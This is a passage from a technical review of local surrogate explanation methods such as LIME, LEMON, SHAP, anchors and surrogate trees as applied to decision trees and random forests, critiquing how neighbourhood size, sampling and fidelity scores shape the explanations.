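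The search is also slow. On a laptop, it took 123 seconds for one person and 147 for the other, trying 10 random widths and then 30 chosen by the optimiser. At LIME's default of 5,000 samples, 40 fits require 200,000 queries to the model. *Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) both describe needing this much computation as a drawback.

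Porcari, Breschi and Formentin (2025), in *AutoLIME and PWA-LIME*, object to the fixed target because it imposes the same trade-off everywhere. For each candidate width, AutoLIME fits the usual weighted linear model, then scores the fit on all the samples without the kernel weights. To compute the score, it divides the residuals by their typical size and adds up their Huber losses, which grow with the square of small residuals but only in proportion to large ones. It selects the width with the lowest total.

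Porcari and colleagues tested this on a small neural network with smooth activations that predicts the motion of an unbalanced disk. AutoLIME correctly selected a wide neighbourhood where the network was nearly linear and a narrow one where it curved sharply. They report no test on a tree.

One can be expected to cause trouble because its outer step rescales the residuals. It therefore ignores their overall size and favours fits that are exactly right for most samples and badly wrong for a few. A flat surrogate fits a single jump in this way. If the border is one standard deviation from the explained point and the Huber loss switches at 1, as in the disk experiment, a flat surrogate that has all weights zero and returns the explained point's own output scores about 0.32 per sample. The least-squares line through all the samples scores about 0.44, which is worse.

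The third approach uses no kernel. *MASALA* (Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) plots each feature of the training data against the model's predictions and divides the plot into intervals where the relationship is roughly linear. To explain a point, it fits a linear regression to the training examples that fall in the same interval as the point on every feature. Once the intervals are fixed, no step is random, so repeated explanations of the same point are identical.

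One of the two models used to test MASALA is a gradient-boosted regressor that predicts how long aircraft engines will last. On 20 test cases, the MASALA surrogate's prediction at the explained point differed from the model's by 35.9 on average. For LIME, the average difference was 70.8 at kernel widths of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, and 67.0 at a width of 1. For comparison, the model's root-mean-square error on the test data is 59.5.

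In this comparison, LIME's errors at the three smaller widths agree to two decimal places, and so do their standard deviations, even though LIME draws random samples. The surrogate's predictions can hardly have depended on the width, which suggests that the fits had failed. MASALA's advantage over a working version of LIME may be smaller than these results indicate.

The error measure is also flawed, because it is calculated only at the explained point, where a constant equal to the model's output has no error. For example, on the second test model, a recurrent neural network that predicts air temperature, LIME's error rounded to 0.0 at a width of 0.1, but its consistency was 0.54 on a scale where identical repeated explanations score 1. At a width of 1, the error rose to 4.66 and the consistency to 0.94.

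Anwar and colleagues normalise the weights before they measure consistency, and Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use the angle between the weight vectors of repeated runs. Both methods detect weight vectors that are tiny but point in random directions, which a score based on absolute spread would count as stable. On the boosted regressor, however, LIME's consistency was highest at the smallest width: 0.84 at 0.1, 0.63 at 0.25 and 0.5, and 0.73 at 1. This goes against the pattern OptiLIME relies on, but the numbers are hard to interpret because those fits appear to have broken down.

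### No size is correct for every question

Experiments with known features can show that a neighbourhood size is bad, for instance because the explanation misses features that the classifier uses. Repeated runs can show that a size is too small for the number of samples. Neither test can identify the correct size for a real forest, because the rules for selecting a size use different criteria.

Methods for choosing the width s disagree on a classifier whose output has a single jump, from 0 to 1, at a distance of 1 from the explained point. Kopper recommends the smallest width that gives stable weights. With 5,000 samples and a tolerated standard error of 10%, that is an s of a little under 0.5, which gives a weight of about 0.09. Choosing the s at which the border has the most influence gives s = 1 and a weight of 0.24. OptiLIME with a target of 0.9 would choose the largest s its search allows,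 and the weight shrinks roughly as 0.4/s. AutoLIME's score ranks a flat line above the unweighted fit. Because the weight for the same classifier varies with s, an analyst who reports a weight should also report s.

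## Experiments that vary where the samples are drawn

Enlarging the neighbourhood is one way to get samples across a border. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, proposed sampling at the border itself instead of around the explained point.

Laugel and colleagues started with a random forest trained on the two-feature half-moons data (two interlocking crescents of points, one per class). The forest had a test AUC of 0.93, meaning that it scored a random member of one class above a random member of the other 93% of the time. They used LIME to explain three scattered points and drew each surrogate's border, the line on which its output is 0.5. The forest's border curves, so the three lines should have had different slopes, but the slopes were similar. Near one of the points, the forest's border slopes down while LIME's line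 slopes up. The line's slope is minus the ratio of the surrogate's two weights, so one of the weights had the wrong sign.

They blame LIME's sampling, which draws from the whole data set and discounts distant samples only mildly. Each fit therefore mostly follows the overall trend of the decision boundary. In a tree, this favours the features used in splits near the root over those that matter only near the leaves.

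### Sampling around the nearest border

Their remedy has four steps:

1. Draw inputs in a sphere around the explained point, and widen the sphere until the classifier gives one of them a different label.
2. Take the closest such input as the new centre.
3. Draw the samples uniformly from a ball around this centre. The radius was 0.3 in their experiments.
4. Run the classifier on the samples and fit the surrogate, counting every sample equally.

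To score a surrogate, Laugel and colleagues drew fresh inputs from a small ball around the explained point (not around the border) and measured how well the surrogate's output separated the forest's two labels. The score is again an AUC. It depends only on how the surrogate ranks the inputs, so it tests the direction of the weight vector and ignores its length. They compared LIME at its default width, LIME with a narrower kernel tuned for each data set, and their own method. The four real data sets used forests of 200 trees:

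| Data | LIME, default | LIME, narrower kernel | Samples around the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

On the half-moons, the narrower kernel accounts for nearly all of the improvement. It hardly helps on the real data, probably because few of LIME's samples are close to the explained point when there are many features.

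For the real data, the radius of the scoring ball was only 5% of the distance from the explained point to the farthest record. If the forest gives every input in the ball the same label, the AUC is undefined, so the scores are informative only for explained points already close to a border. For those points, sampling around the point and sampling around the border are nearly the same. The method makes the most difference for points far from any border, but the results provide little evidence about them. Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that a radius too small to reach the border makes the score less relevant.

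### Whether the weights still describe the explained point

In the loan tree example, suppose the lender approves applicants with a predicted probability of at least 0.5, and the surrogate explains the decision, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. For the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 8, the nearest border is at a debt of 10. A ball of radius 5 around the closest point on that border contains no other border. With two features and a straight border through the centre of the ball, a jump of J gives a weight of 0.85 · J/r, where r is the radius. Here J is −1 and r is 5, so the weights are −0.17 per thousand of debt and exactly 0 for income.

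An applicant with the same income and a debt of 2 gets the same weights, despite being four times as far from the border. Sampling from a normal distribution around each applicant, with s = 5, would give debt weights of −0.072 for the nearer applicant and −0.022 for the farther one. Weights from samples drawn at the border don't reflect the applicant's distance from it, so the analyst has to report that distance separately.

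The explanation can also switch completely from one feature to the other. With an income of 35.5 and a debt of 4, the income border is nearer, and all the weight goes to income. If the debt rises to 5, the debt border becomes nearer, and all the weight goes to debt.

So the weights describe the nearest border, and the explained point only determines which border that is. For a single tree, the linear fit is then almost redundant, because "the decision changes at a debt of 10" is more informative than a weight of −0.17. In a forest, many small steps can add up to a slanting border. If the ball is wide compared with the steps, the fit gives the mix of features that crosses that border most directly.

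In *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020) make a good case for explaining the decision rather than the probability. They argue that someone refused a mortgage may not care what would have moved the estimated risk of default from 0.62 to 0.61, but probably does care what would have changed the decision. They interpret the surrogate's weights as the direction of the smallest change that switches the class. They also note that class probabilities are often poorly calibrated, which makes them harder to interpret than the labels.

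In *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) credit the method with making clear which part of the border matters. They object that the size of the ball is still arbitrary and that a full explanation may need several border points in different directions. For example, the loan applicant would also be refused if their income fell to 30, but the explanation gives income no weight.

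Finding the nearest border is hard in practice. Vlassopoulos and colleagues consider dense sampling in a ball hopeless with more than a few features, because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of features. This overstates the problem for the linear fit, which doesn't need dense coverage to estimate an intercept and one coefficient per feature. It is a fairer criticism of the search for the border. With twenty features and 1,000 inputs per sphere, the sphere's radius has to be about 1.6 times the distance to a flat border before the sphere is likely to contain even one input beyond it. By then the search may have found a different border.

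Vlassopoulos and colleagues search along straight lines instead. They take the nearest training records with the opposite label and repeatedly halve the line between each record and the explained point until they locate a change of label. This works for any number of features and needs no gradient. On several standard tabular data sets, their surrogates approximated the nearest part of the border better than LIME's. *LEAFAGE* (2018) makes more use of real data. It finds the closest training record of the opposite class and fits its linear model to other real records around that record.

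*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) fits the surrogate to pairs of inputs that lie just on either side of the decision boundary. It had the highest fidelity for 16 of the 18 neural networks tested. It is less certain to work on trees, because most of the attacks it uses to reach the boundary follow the model's gradient, which is zero in a tree. A search that needs only the model's outputs would avoid this problem.

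### Drawing samples directly from the neighbourhood

LEMON, the 2023 method that the previous section compared with LIME, draws its samples close to the explained point instead of discounting distant ones:

1. Draw a random direction, by scaling a vector of independent normal numbers to a length of 1.
2. Draw a distance r with a probability density proportional to K(r) · rⁿ⁻¹, where K is the kernel and n the number of features.
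3. Move that distance from the explained point in that direction.
4. Fit the surrogate with every sample counting equally.

The factor rⁿ⁻¹ appears because a sphere's surface grows with its radius. If K is constant up to a maximum radius, the sampled distance is that radius times U^(1/n), where U is a uniform random number between 0 and 1. LIME's bell-shaped kernel has no such formula, so LEMON computes the distances numerically and cuts off the outermost 0.1%.

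One test used a classifier that returns "true" inside a box and "false" outside it, with the explained point in the middle of one face. Only the feature perpendicular to that face should get any weight, because the borders on the other features come in pairs whose effects cancel. The LEMON paper measured the angle between the surrogate's weights and the correct direction as the number of features increased. At kernel widths of 0.1 to 0.4, LIME's direction was well off with 10 to 20 features, and with 15 features it gave substantial weight to many that should have had none. LEMON stayed close to the correct direction throughout. LIME failed because it had too few samples near the explained point, not because the ridge penalty shrank its weights, since the angle doesn't depend on the length of the weight vector.

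LEMON had a lower error than LIME at all six kernel widths on the wine and diabetes forests from the previous section and on a third forest trained on breast cancer data. Its error was 60% lower on average. The largest improvement was on the breast cancer forest at LIME's default width, where the root-mean-square error fell from 0.367 with LIME to 0.065 with LEMON.

LEMON was almost certain to win every comparison. The test inputs came from the same distribution as its own samples, and least squares finds the linear model with the lowest squared error on the distribution it fits, so no linear surrogate could have beaten it except through sampling noise. The results show how far LIME is from the best linear surrogate for the neighbourhood it is supposed to describe, but not whether that neighbourhood is the right one. At the default width on the breast cancer data, the test inputs were on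 average 2,409 units from the explained point, while the real training records were 492 units away. A surrogate with an error of 0.065 there describes the forest's behaviour accurately, but mostly on inputs unlike any patient. *Improving Local Fidelity Through Sampling and Modeling Nonlinearity* (2025) uses LEMON's sampling but replaces the linear surrogate with a nonlinear one.

### Fitting on one distribution and scoring on another

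Any fidelity score involves two distributions, one for the samples used to fit the surrogate and one for the inputs used to score it. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, calls them the fitting distribution and the evaluation distribution, and shows that the choice of evaluation distribution can hide errors even when both are the same.

Burger trained a small neural network on the half-moons dataset and fitted surrogates at 50 points near the network's decision border. The mean squared difference between surrogate and network was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood, but about twice that, 0.109, within a distance of 0.3 from the explained point. Only 4.3% of the test samples were that close, so they barely affected the overall score. The contrast is larger when the classifier jumps abruptly from 0 to 1. If the explained point is on the border and the samples are normally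 distributed, the best-fitting line has a mean squared error of 0.091 overall but a squared error of 0.25 at the border, where the line returns 0.5 and the classifier returns 0 or 1.

Burger's main experiment compares six ways of drawing samples for the same forest. The forest had 100 trees and used six features of the Adult data, a 1994 US census extract: age, weekly hours, type of employer, marital status, occupation and family relationship. For each of 250 explained points, Burger drew a reference sample of 1,500 from the 150 nearest training records, with replacement. Burger then drew a second sample from the same records to measure ordinary sampling noise. Three schemes shuffled columns of the reference sample independently, which keeps each feature's values but breaks the links between features. The sixth scheme was LIME's own sampler with binning turned off. All six surrogates used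 LIME's weighting and ridge regression, and Burger scored them on the 50 nearest records that the forest had not trained on.

| Samples | Squared disagreement | Distance between weight vectors | Top feature changed | Samples flagged as anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real neighbours (reference) | 0.0064 | – | – | 4.2% |
| Real neighbours, redrawn | 0.0064 | 0.019 | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 0.0064 | 0.052 | 16.4% | 4.4% |
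| Categorical columns shuffled | 0.0066 | 0.048 | 17.6% | 4.8% |
| All columns shuffled | 0.0066 | 0.060 | 20.4% | 4.8% |
| LIME's own sampler | 0.0172 | 0.247 | 90.0% | 35.9% |

The distances and the changes in top feature are relative to the reference. The anomaly detector flags samples that are unusually far from real records. It flagged 35.9% of LIME's samples, about three and a half times the 10.1% it flagged among real held-out records.

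The top feature differed in 90% of cases, but this large effect has more than one possible cause. Burger warns that LIME's sampler differs from the other five schemes in scale as well as construction, because it draws from the whole population's range of values while they reuse 150 close neighbours. The experiment can't separate the effects of scale and construction. Shuffling the samples broke all the links between features and changed the top feature in 20.4% of cases, compared with 8.0% for a simple redraw. This suggests that broken links account for only a small part of the effect, but the test is weak because close neighbours resemble each other and shuffling them creates few unusual combinations of values.

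Part of the effect may come from the reference. If nearly all 150 neighbours share the explained person's marital status, that feature hardly varies, so the fit has little basis for giving it any weight, even if the forest relies on it heavily. LIME's sampler varies marital status for everyone. A change in the top feature therefore doesn't show that LIME's answer is the wrong one, and Burger presents these changes as a measure of sensitivity, not correctness.

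The comparison of errors also favours the reference, which was both fitted and scored on real neighbours, whereas LIME's surrogate was fitted to one population and scored on another. An analyst who wanted to know how the forest responds to unusual applicants would score the surrogates on unusual applicants, and LIME might do better there.

### Why weights can move while fidelity barely does

In Burger's table, shuffling all the columns changed the top feature in a fifth of cases but raised the squared disagreement by only 2%. This is less strange than it looks. If the best linear fit has the weights w and the analyst uses w + δ instead, with the best intercept for those weights, the mean squared error rises by

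δᵀ C δ

where C is the covariance matrix of the inputs used for scoring. The rise is quadratic, so small changes in the weights cost very little. A shift of 0.06 in the weight of a feature with a variance of 1 adds 0.0036, and close neighbours usually vary much less than that.

Some changes to the weights add even less error when features are correlated. Suppose two features, each with a variance of 1, have weights of 0.2 and 0.1. Swapping the weights reverses the features' ranking and adds 0.02 to the squared error if the features are independent, but only 0.001 if their correlation is 0.95. The surrogate makes almost the same predictions after the swap because the two features nearly always move together.

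Jumps also make a small loss of fit harder to notice, because even the best-fitting line leaves a large error. If that line explains 55% of a forest's variance, no other line can explain the remaining 45%. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* found the same pattern on another forest trained on the Adult data. Replacing each age with the midpoint of one of three equally wide bins moved LIME's weight for age by 3.2 times its normal variation between runs, although the median R-squared hardly changed. With finer bins, the weight mostly changed by less than it varied between runs.

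An analyst therefore can't use fidelity to determine which of two sampling schemes gives the better weights. Someone has to decide which inputs the explanation is about. Sarpong and Commey similarly call locality a modelling assumption about which perturbations should stand in for nearby alternatives.

### Realistic or independent samples

Researchers disagree about whether the sampled inputs should look like real data. The choice affects the weights for the classifier from the theory section, which returns 1 only when x₁ exceeds 1 and x₂ exceeds 0. With the explained point at (0, 0.5) and s = 1, independent normal samples give weights of 0.167 on x₁ and 0.056 on x₂. If the samples have a correlation of 0.9, as they might in real data, the weights become 0.242 and 0.0002. The threshold on x₂ matters only when x₁ is above 1, and at that correlation almost no samples have x₁ above 1 and a negative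 x₂. Independent samples include more of these inputs, which the classifier rejects, so they show the effect of x₂.

Hooker and Mentch (2019) argue for realistic samples in *Please Stop Permuting Features*. They study methods that shuffle one feature and measure how the predictions change. Like LIME's independent sampling, shuffling creates unrealistic combinations of features. For example, a model with both sex and pregnancy status would have to make predictions for pregnant men. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on data in which only x₁ affects the outcome, but x₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. The forest ignored x₂ where there were data. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, each tree returned a local average from whichever populated corner its splits happened to extend into that space. The predictions there depended on x₂, so shuffling made an irrelevant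 feature look important.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn about the outcome, but less clearly so for someone who wants to learn about the forest, because the forest does respond to x₂ in those corners. If a model behaves quite differently on unrealistic inputs than on real ones, weights fitted to unrealistic samples can also misrepresent its normal behaviour.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue the opposite in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They treat a model's input features as causes of its output, regardless of the causal relations in the outside world. They argue that an analyst should therefore measure a feature's effect by setting its value without changing the others, even if the features normally change together. Their example is a model that returns x₁ and ignores x₂, on data where the two are always equal. Sampling only realistic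 inputs gives x₂ some of the credit for the output.

Janzing and colleagues discuss Shapley values, which divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features, but their example also applies to LIME. On realistic samples, any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly, and the ridge penalty picks equal ones, about 0.5 each. Independent samples give 1 and 0. Realistic samples can give weight to an unused feature even when the features are uncorrelated, as the three-point example in the theory section showed. The argument doesn't fully justify LIME's sampler, because Janzing and colleagues remove only the dependence between the features they set and the rest, while LIME also removes the dependence among the rest.

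Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right way to sample depends on the purpose, and test this with Shapley values for linear models. In a loan example, they ranked each applicant's features and set them to their average values one by one, starting with the top feature. The predicted risk of default fell much more when the ranking came from sampling that broke the correlations between features, because sampling that kept them had given credit to features the model barely used. In a genetic example, the aim was to find the 40 genes out of 1,000 that determined a simulated drug response. The ranking from sampling that kept the correlations found more of them. The model had picked a few genes out of each correlated group, and spreading the credit across the group recovered some that the model had missed.

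For a rejected applicant who wants to know what would change a lender's decision, this favours independent samples, as long as the changes they describe are possible, and many may not be. Burger added normal noise to five numerical features of the Adult data and found that 72.9% of the samples broke a physical constraint, mostly through a negative capital gain or loss. Preserving the correlations didn't help (73.2%), because both values are zero for most people and a normal distribution centred on zero is negative half the time. Samples drawn from real neighbours never broke a constraint. A tree has no split below the smallest value in its training data, so it treats a capital gain of −500 like a gain of 0. That output is reasonable, but the surrogate's slope then averages over values the feature can never take.

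Realistic sampling requires the analyst to estimate how the features depend on each other, which is hard with many features. Reusing real neighbours avoids this estimate but limits the fit to the variation among those neighbours. Burger advises analysts to state their purpose, disclosing any reliance on implausible records when they explain plausible ones, and saying so when they are studying hypothetical inputs.

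Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, showed eight versions of Shapley values to 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, who completed 3,735 case reviews. The models were logistic regressions and gradient-boosted trees. Participants found the version with fully independent samples the clearest, with odds of a "clear" rating 1.52 times the average. The version that preserved the dependence between features raised their confidence the most, with an odds ratio of 1.58 compared with no explanation. None of the eight versions made their decisions reliably more accurate. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues regard higher confidence without higher accuracy as a risk because it can lead analysts to rely too heavily on the model.

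## Comparisons with other explanations of tree models

People usually want an explanation so they can predict how the classifier would treat other inputs, such as the same applicant with less debt. In the November 2026 revision of their paper, Günther and colleagues judge explanation methods by whether they allow any such inference. Their definition makes it possible to compare a linear surrogate with methods that produce rules, scores or small trees.

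### What the user can rule out

Let F be the set of classifiers that the user considers possible, for example all trees of depth 3. Knowing the prediction at the explained point reduces F to F_predict, the classifiers that make this prediction. Knowing the explanation reduces it again, to F_explain, the classifiers that would also receive the same explanation. For a random sample S of other inputs, write F|S for all the combinations of outputs that classifiers in F can produce on S. The explanation is informative if, for large enough samples,

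Pr(F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S) > 0

The symbol ⊊ means that the left-hand set lacks at least one combination from the right-hand set. The gradient fails this test even for trees of depth 3.

For trees of unlimited depth, scores from SHAP, the best-known method based on Shapley values, do not constrain the tree's outputs at random inputs. SHAP keeps some features at the explained point's values and averages over the others, so its scores depend only on the average output and on outputs at inputs that share at least one exact value with the explained point. Random inputs from a continuous distribution almost never share such a value. A deep tree can therefore put each random input in a tiny leaf with any output, adjust its outputs elsewhere to restore the average, and keep the same SHAP scores.

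SHAP becomes informative if the user knows that the tree's depth is at most K. Such a tree has at most 2ᴷ leaves. The explained point and 2ᴷ − 1 other inputs with different outputs occupy all of these leaves, which leaves no way to adjust the tree's SHAP scores. This requires 7 other inputs at depth 3 and more than a million at depth 20. For a forest, a depth limit on the individual trees is of very little use, because a forest of 200 trees of depth 10 could have a depth of 2,000 when written as a single tree.

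More explanations don't help. Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results for unlimited depth still hold for any finite number of explained points.

### Linear surrogates under the same definition

None of their main theorems covers a linear fit to samples from a tree. They list LIME among the variants of the gradient and extend many of their negative results to anything determined by the raw gradient. LIME's weights on a tree are not determined by it, because the gradient is zero for nearly every tree and point while the weights differ. The reasoning in their proofs still applies to LIME, and it gives the same split as for SHAP.

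If tree depth is unlimited, LIME's weights give no information about the classifier's outputs on a new random sample. Suppose LIME queries the classifier at 5,000 random points. The new sample almost certainly contains none of them. For any set of outputs on the new sample, some deep tree produces those outputs and also matches the classifier at all 5,000 points, so LIME gives it the same weights.

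When depth is limited to K, a tree that can separate the explained point and 2ᴷ − 1 other inputs can give those inputs outputs that all differ but are extremely close to the prediction at the explained point. The prediction alone doesn't rule out such a tree. But any such tree has no leaves left for other outputs, so its output is nearly constant everywhere and its surrogate weights are nearly zero. A non-zero surrogate weight therefore rules it out if the outputs are close enough together. This makes non-zero weights informative for trees of depth 3, unlike the gradient.

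I think the negative result for deep trees is less damaging than it sounds. The same argument applies if the user receives all 5,000 raw outputs instead of the weights, and few people would call those outputs useless. The definition covers only what a user can exclude with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave a version with high-probability conclusions to future work, but accept that uninformative explanations can still help with debugging and exploration.

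### One applicant, five explanations

The main alternatives give different kinds of answers for the loan applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 8. The lender approves applicants with a predicted probability of at least 0.5.

| Explanation | Answer for this applicant | Access | What the analyst still chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear surrogate, s = 5 | −0.036 per thousand of debt, 0.0057 per thousand of income | Queries | Sampling distribution, kernel width |
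| Shapley values | 0.45 for income, 0.25 for debt | The tree, or queries | Background data |
| If-then rule | Approve if income is over 30 and debt is at most 10 | Queries | Sampling distribution, required precision |
| Nearest change of decision | Debt just above 10 | Queries, or the tree for a guarantee | Distance measure |
| Surrogate tree | Splits near an income of 30 and a debt of 10 | Queries | Neighbourhood, depth |

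### Shapley values

Shapley values show how much each feature contributed to the gap between this prediction and the average prediction on some background data. Let v(J) be the average output when the features in J keep the applicant's values and the rest take values from the background. With d features, the score of feature j is

Φⱼ = Σ_J [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] · (v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J))

where J runs over all sets of the other features. The scores in the table use a single background applicant with an income of 20, a debt of 15 and a prediction of 0.2. Changing the income to 40 raises the probability by 0.2 if the debt is still 15, and by 0.7 if the debt is already 8. The average is 0.45. Changing the debt adds either 0 or 0.5, for an average of 0.25.

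TreeSHAP computes these scores exactly from the splits and leaf values, without enumerating every set of features. The best argument for Shapley values on trees is that the scores have no sampling noise and add up to the full gap of 0.7. But TreeSHAP needs access to the splits and leaf values, so it can't explain nearest-neighbour voting or a classifier that the analyst can only query.

The background matters as much here as the neighbourhood does for LIME. With a background applicant who has an income of 35 and a debt of 15, the income score drops to 0 and the debt score rises to 0.5. Another version of TreeSHAP takes no separate background data and weights each branch by the number of training examples that went down it, so its scores depend on the training set instead.

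Shapley values also don't measure distance to a border. With either background, an applicant with a debt of 2 gets the same scores as one with a debt of 9.9. Their signs have a different meaning from the signs of a surrogate's weights. A debt score of 0.25 means that this applicant's low debt helped, whereas a weight of −0.036 means that more debt would hurt.

Kernel SHAP estimates the same scores from queries alone, using a weighted linear fit. Its features record whether each value comes from the applicant or the background, and a sample with k of the d values from the applicant has the weight

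(d − 1) / [ (d choose k) · k · (d − k) ]

This weight is infinite when k is 0 or d, which forces the fit to match the background output and the applicant's prediction exactly. In the loan example, the fit predicts 0.65 when only the income comes from the applicant and 0.45 when only the debt does. The tree outputs 0.4 and 0.2, so both predictions are 0.25 too high. Shapley values are thus also the coefficients of a linear function that fits a step function badly. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) explain that the kernel is meant to produce Shapley values rather than an accurate local surrogate, and that its samples are not neighbours of the explained point.

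Mixing values from two applicants can also create inputs that never occur. In an example from Günther and colleagues, two features are always equal. SHAP is then uninformative for functions that are piecewise constant on a grid and have an average output of zero, because changing a function's outputs only where the two features differ can produce any possible SHAP scores.

### If-then rules

An anchor is a rule that the explained point satisfies and under which the classifier usually predicts the same class as it does for that point. Its precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get that class, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who had introduced LIME, proposed anchors in 2018.

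For axis-parallel trees, a rule has the same shape as the model's regions. "Income over 30 and debt at most 10" has a precision of 1 for the loan applicant and states both thresholds. If the tree is available, the path to the applicant's leaf already provides such a rule. Searching for anchors is more useful when the analyst has only query access, or when the classifier is a forest and no single path explains the result.

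The analyst still has to choose a distribution. With normal samples around the applicant and s = 5, the shorter rule "income over 30" has a precision of 66%. Its precision would be lower among applicants with larger debts. Koriche and colleagues add that the search is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find a short rule, and that finding the best rules is computationally hard even for a single decision tree.

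Günther and colleagues prove that anchors with perfect precision are informative for trees of any depth, because they fix the class throughout a box. Anchors with imperfect precision are uninformative if tree depth is unlimited, because the exceptions could be anywhere in the box. Sampling alone can't establish that an anchor's precision is perfect. Even if 5,000 samples all have the same class, the share of exceptions could still be as high as 0.06% at 95% confidence.

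The closest input with a different class is also informative at any tree depth, provided the analyst knows it is the closest, because every closer input must then have the applicant's class. Practical search methods usually find a nearby input with a different class without proving that it is the closest, and such an input is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth. For a single tree, the analyst can prove that an input is the closest by checking every leaf.

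### Surrogates that are trees

A surrogate can also keep LIME's sampling but replace the linear model with another kind, such as a small decision tree. The explanation then describes how the output varies across a neighbourhood, including thresholds and interactions that a linear model can't show. This method still only requires querying the classifier, but the analyst has to choose the neighbourhood, as with LIME. On the loan classifier, a small surrogate tree could fit almost perfectly, which no linear model can do.

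*LIMETREE* (Sokol and Flach, 2025) fits one regression tree to the probabilities of several classes at once. LIME fits a separate linear model for each class, and the resulting explanations can be hard to reconcile. The surrogate tree grows until its error falls below a chosen level. In one variant, each leaf then predicts the model's actual output for one representative input. If every combination of the surrogate's yes/no features corresponds to exactly one input, the rules and counterfactuals from this tree match the model exactly.

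This works for images and text but not for binned tabular data, where many inputs have the same yes/no answers. On the Wine data, the ordinary surrogate tree had a weighted squared error of 0.008 for the top class, compared with 0.029 for LIME and 0.554 for the variant with the guarantee. On forest-cover data, the errors were 0.006, 0.059 and 0.456, in the same order. The explained models were a logistic regression for Wine and a neural network for forest cover, so these results don't show how much a surrogate tree improves on a linear one when the explained model is itself a tree.

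With default binning, a surrogate tree could represent interactions between bins, but it couldn't find the tree classifier's debt threshold of 10 inside the bin from 7 to 12. Sokol and Flach suggest training the surrogate on the original feature values instead, which would remove this limit.

They also ran a pilot study with eight participants, six of whom had a background in machine learning. Each participant saw an image containing three objects and answered questions such as how the cat's presence affects the model's confidence that there is a dog. The participants used six LIME explanations in one part of the study and a single surrogate tree covering the same six predictions in the other. They answered 25% more questions correctly with the tree, but all rated LIME easy or very easy to use and the tree difficult or very difficult.

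The authors suspect that participants misread LIME's explanations and were overconfident. That is plausible, but eight people are too few to establish it. The tree also differed from LIME in two ways at once, since it replaced lines with branches and combined six separate explanations into one. The model was an image classifier, so the study does not show whether people understand a tabular tree classifier better through lines or branches.

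Bouyahia and Kalogeratos tested a softer kind of surrogate tree in March 2026. They first fit an ordinary tree to the samples, then replace each hard split with a smooth transition, tanh(γu), where u is the distance from the threshold and γ sets the sharpness. Gradient descent then adjusts the splits and leaf values together. They call the result a neural decision tree. The explained model was a neural network with four hidden layers on each of eight tabular data sets:

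| Data | R², line | R², ordinary tree | R², neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Forest cover | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| California housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The linear surrogate beat the ordinary tree on the last two data sets and both trees on Ames housing. It was also more stable. On the digits data, the average cosine similarity between repeated explanations was 0.980 for the linear surrogate and 0.816 for the neural decision tree. The ranking could be different for tree models, because a random forest appears only in an illustration with two wine features and no fidelity score.

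For their continuity proof, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos define the explanation as the gradient of the soft tree. As the splits get sharper, the soft tree becomes more like a real tree, and its gradient away from the thresholds becomes just as useless. At a distance of 1 from a threshold, the slope of tanh(γu) is 0.42 when γ = 1, the value they used, but only 0.0009 when γ = 5.

### A curved surrogate on random forests

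Of these comparisons, only the one from HF-LIME (Shrestha et al., December 2025) includes fidelity scores for a tree model. The method's surrogate is a regression spline (MARS), which adds up hinge functions such as max(0, xⱼ − t) and max(0, t − xⱼ) and can multiply them to represent interactions. The resulting surface is continuous and has bends.

HF-LIME draws its samples in the same way as LEMON, whose surrogate is a line. Comparing the two therefore comes close to isolating the effect of the surrogate's form, which a comparison with LIME wouldn't do. These are the root-mean-square errors on forests of 200 trees:

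| Data | Line, width 0.1 | Spline, width 0.1 | Line, width 1 | Spline, width 1 | Line, default width | Spline, default width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.120 | 0.051 | 0.124 | 0.065 |
| Diabetes | 0.036 | 0.009 | 0.088 | 0.054 | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| Breast cancer | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0.065 | 0.040 |
| Credit | 0.045 | 0.018 | 0.150 | 0.074 | 0.145 | 0.090 |
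| Liver | 0.063 | 0.041 | 0.093 | 0.065 | 0.093 | 0.068 |

The spline had a lower error on every data set and at all six widths tested. The reduction averages about 47% over the forests, more than the 32% that Shrestha and colleagues report across forests, naive Bayes classifiers and neural networks together. A forest's output often rises in many small steps and then levels off, and a hinge can follow that shape.

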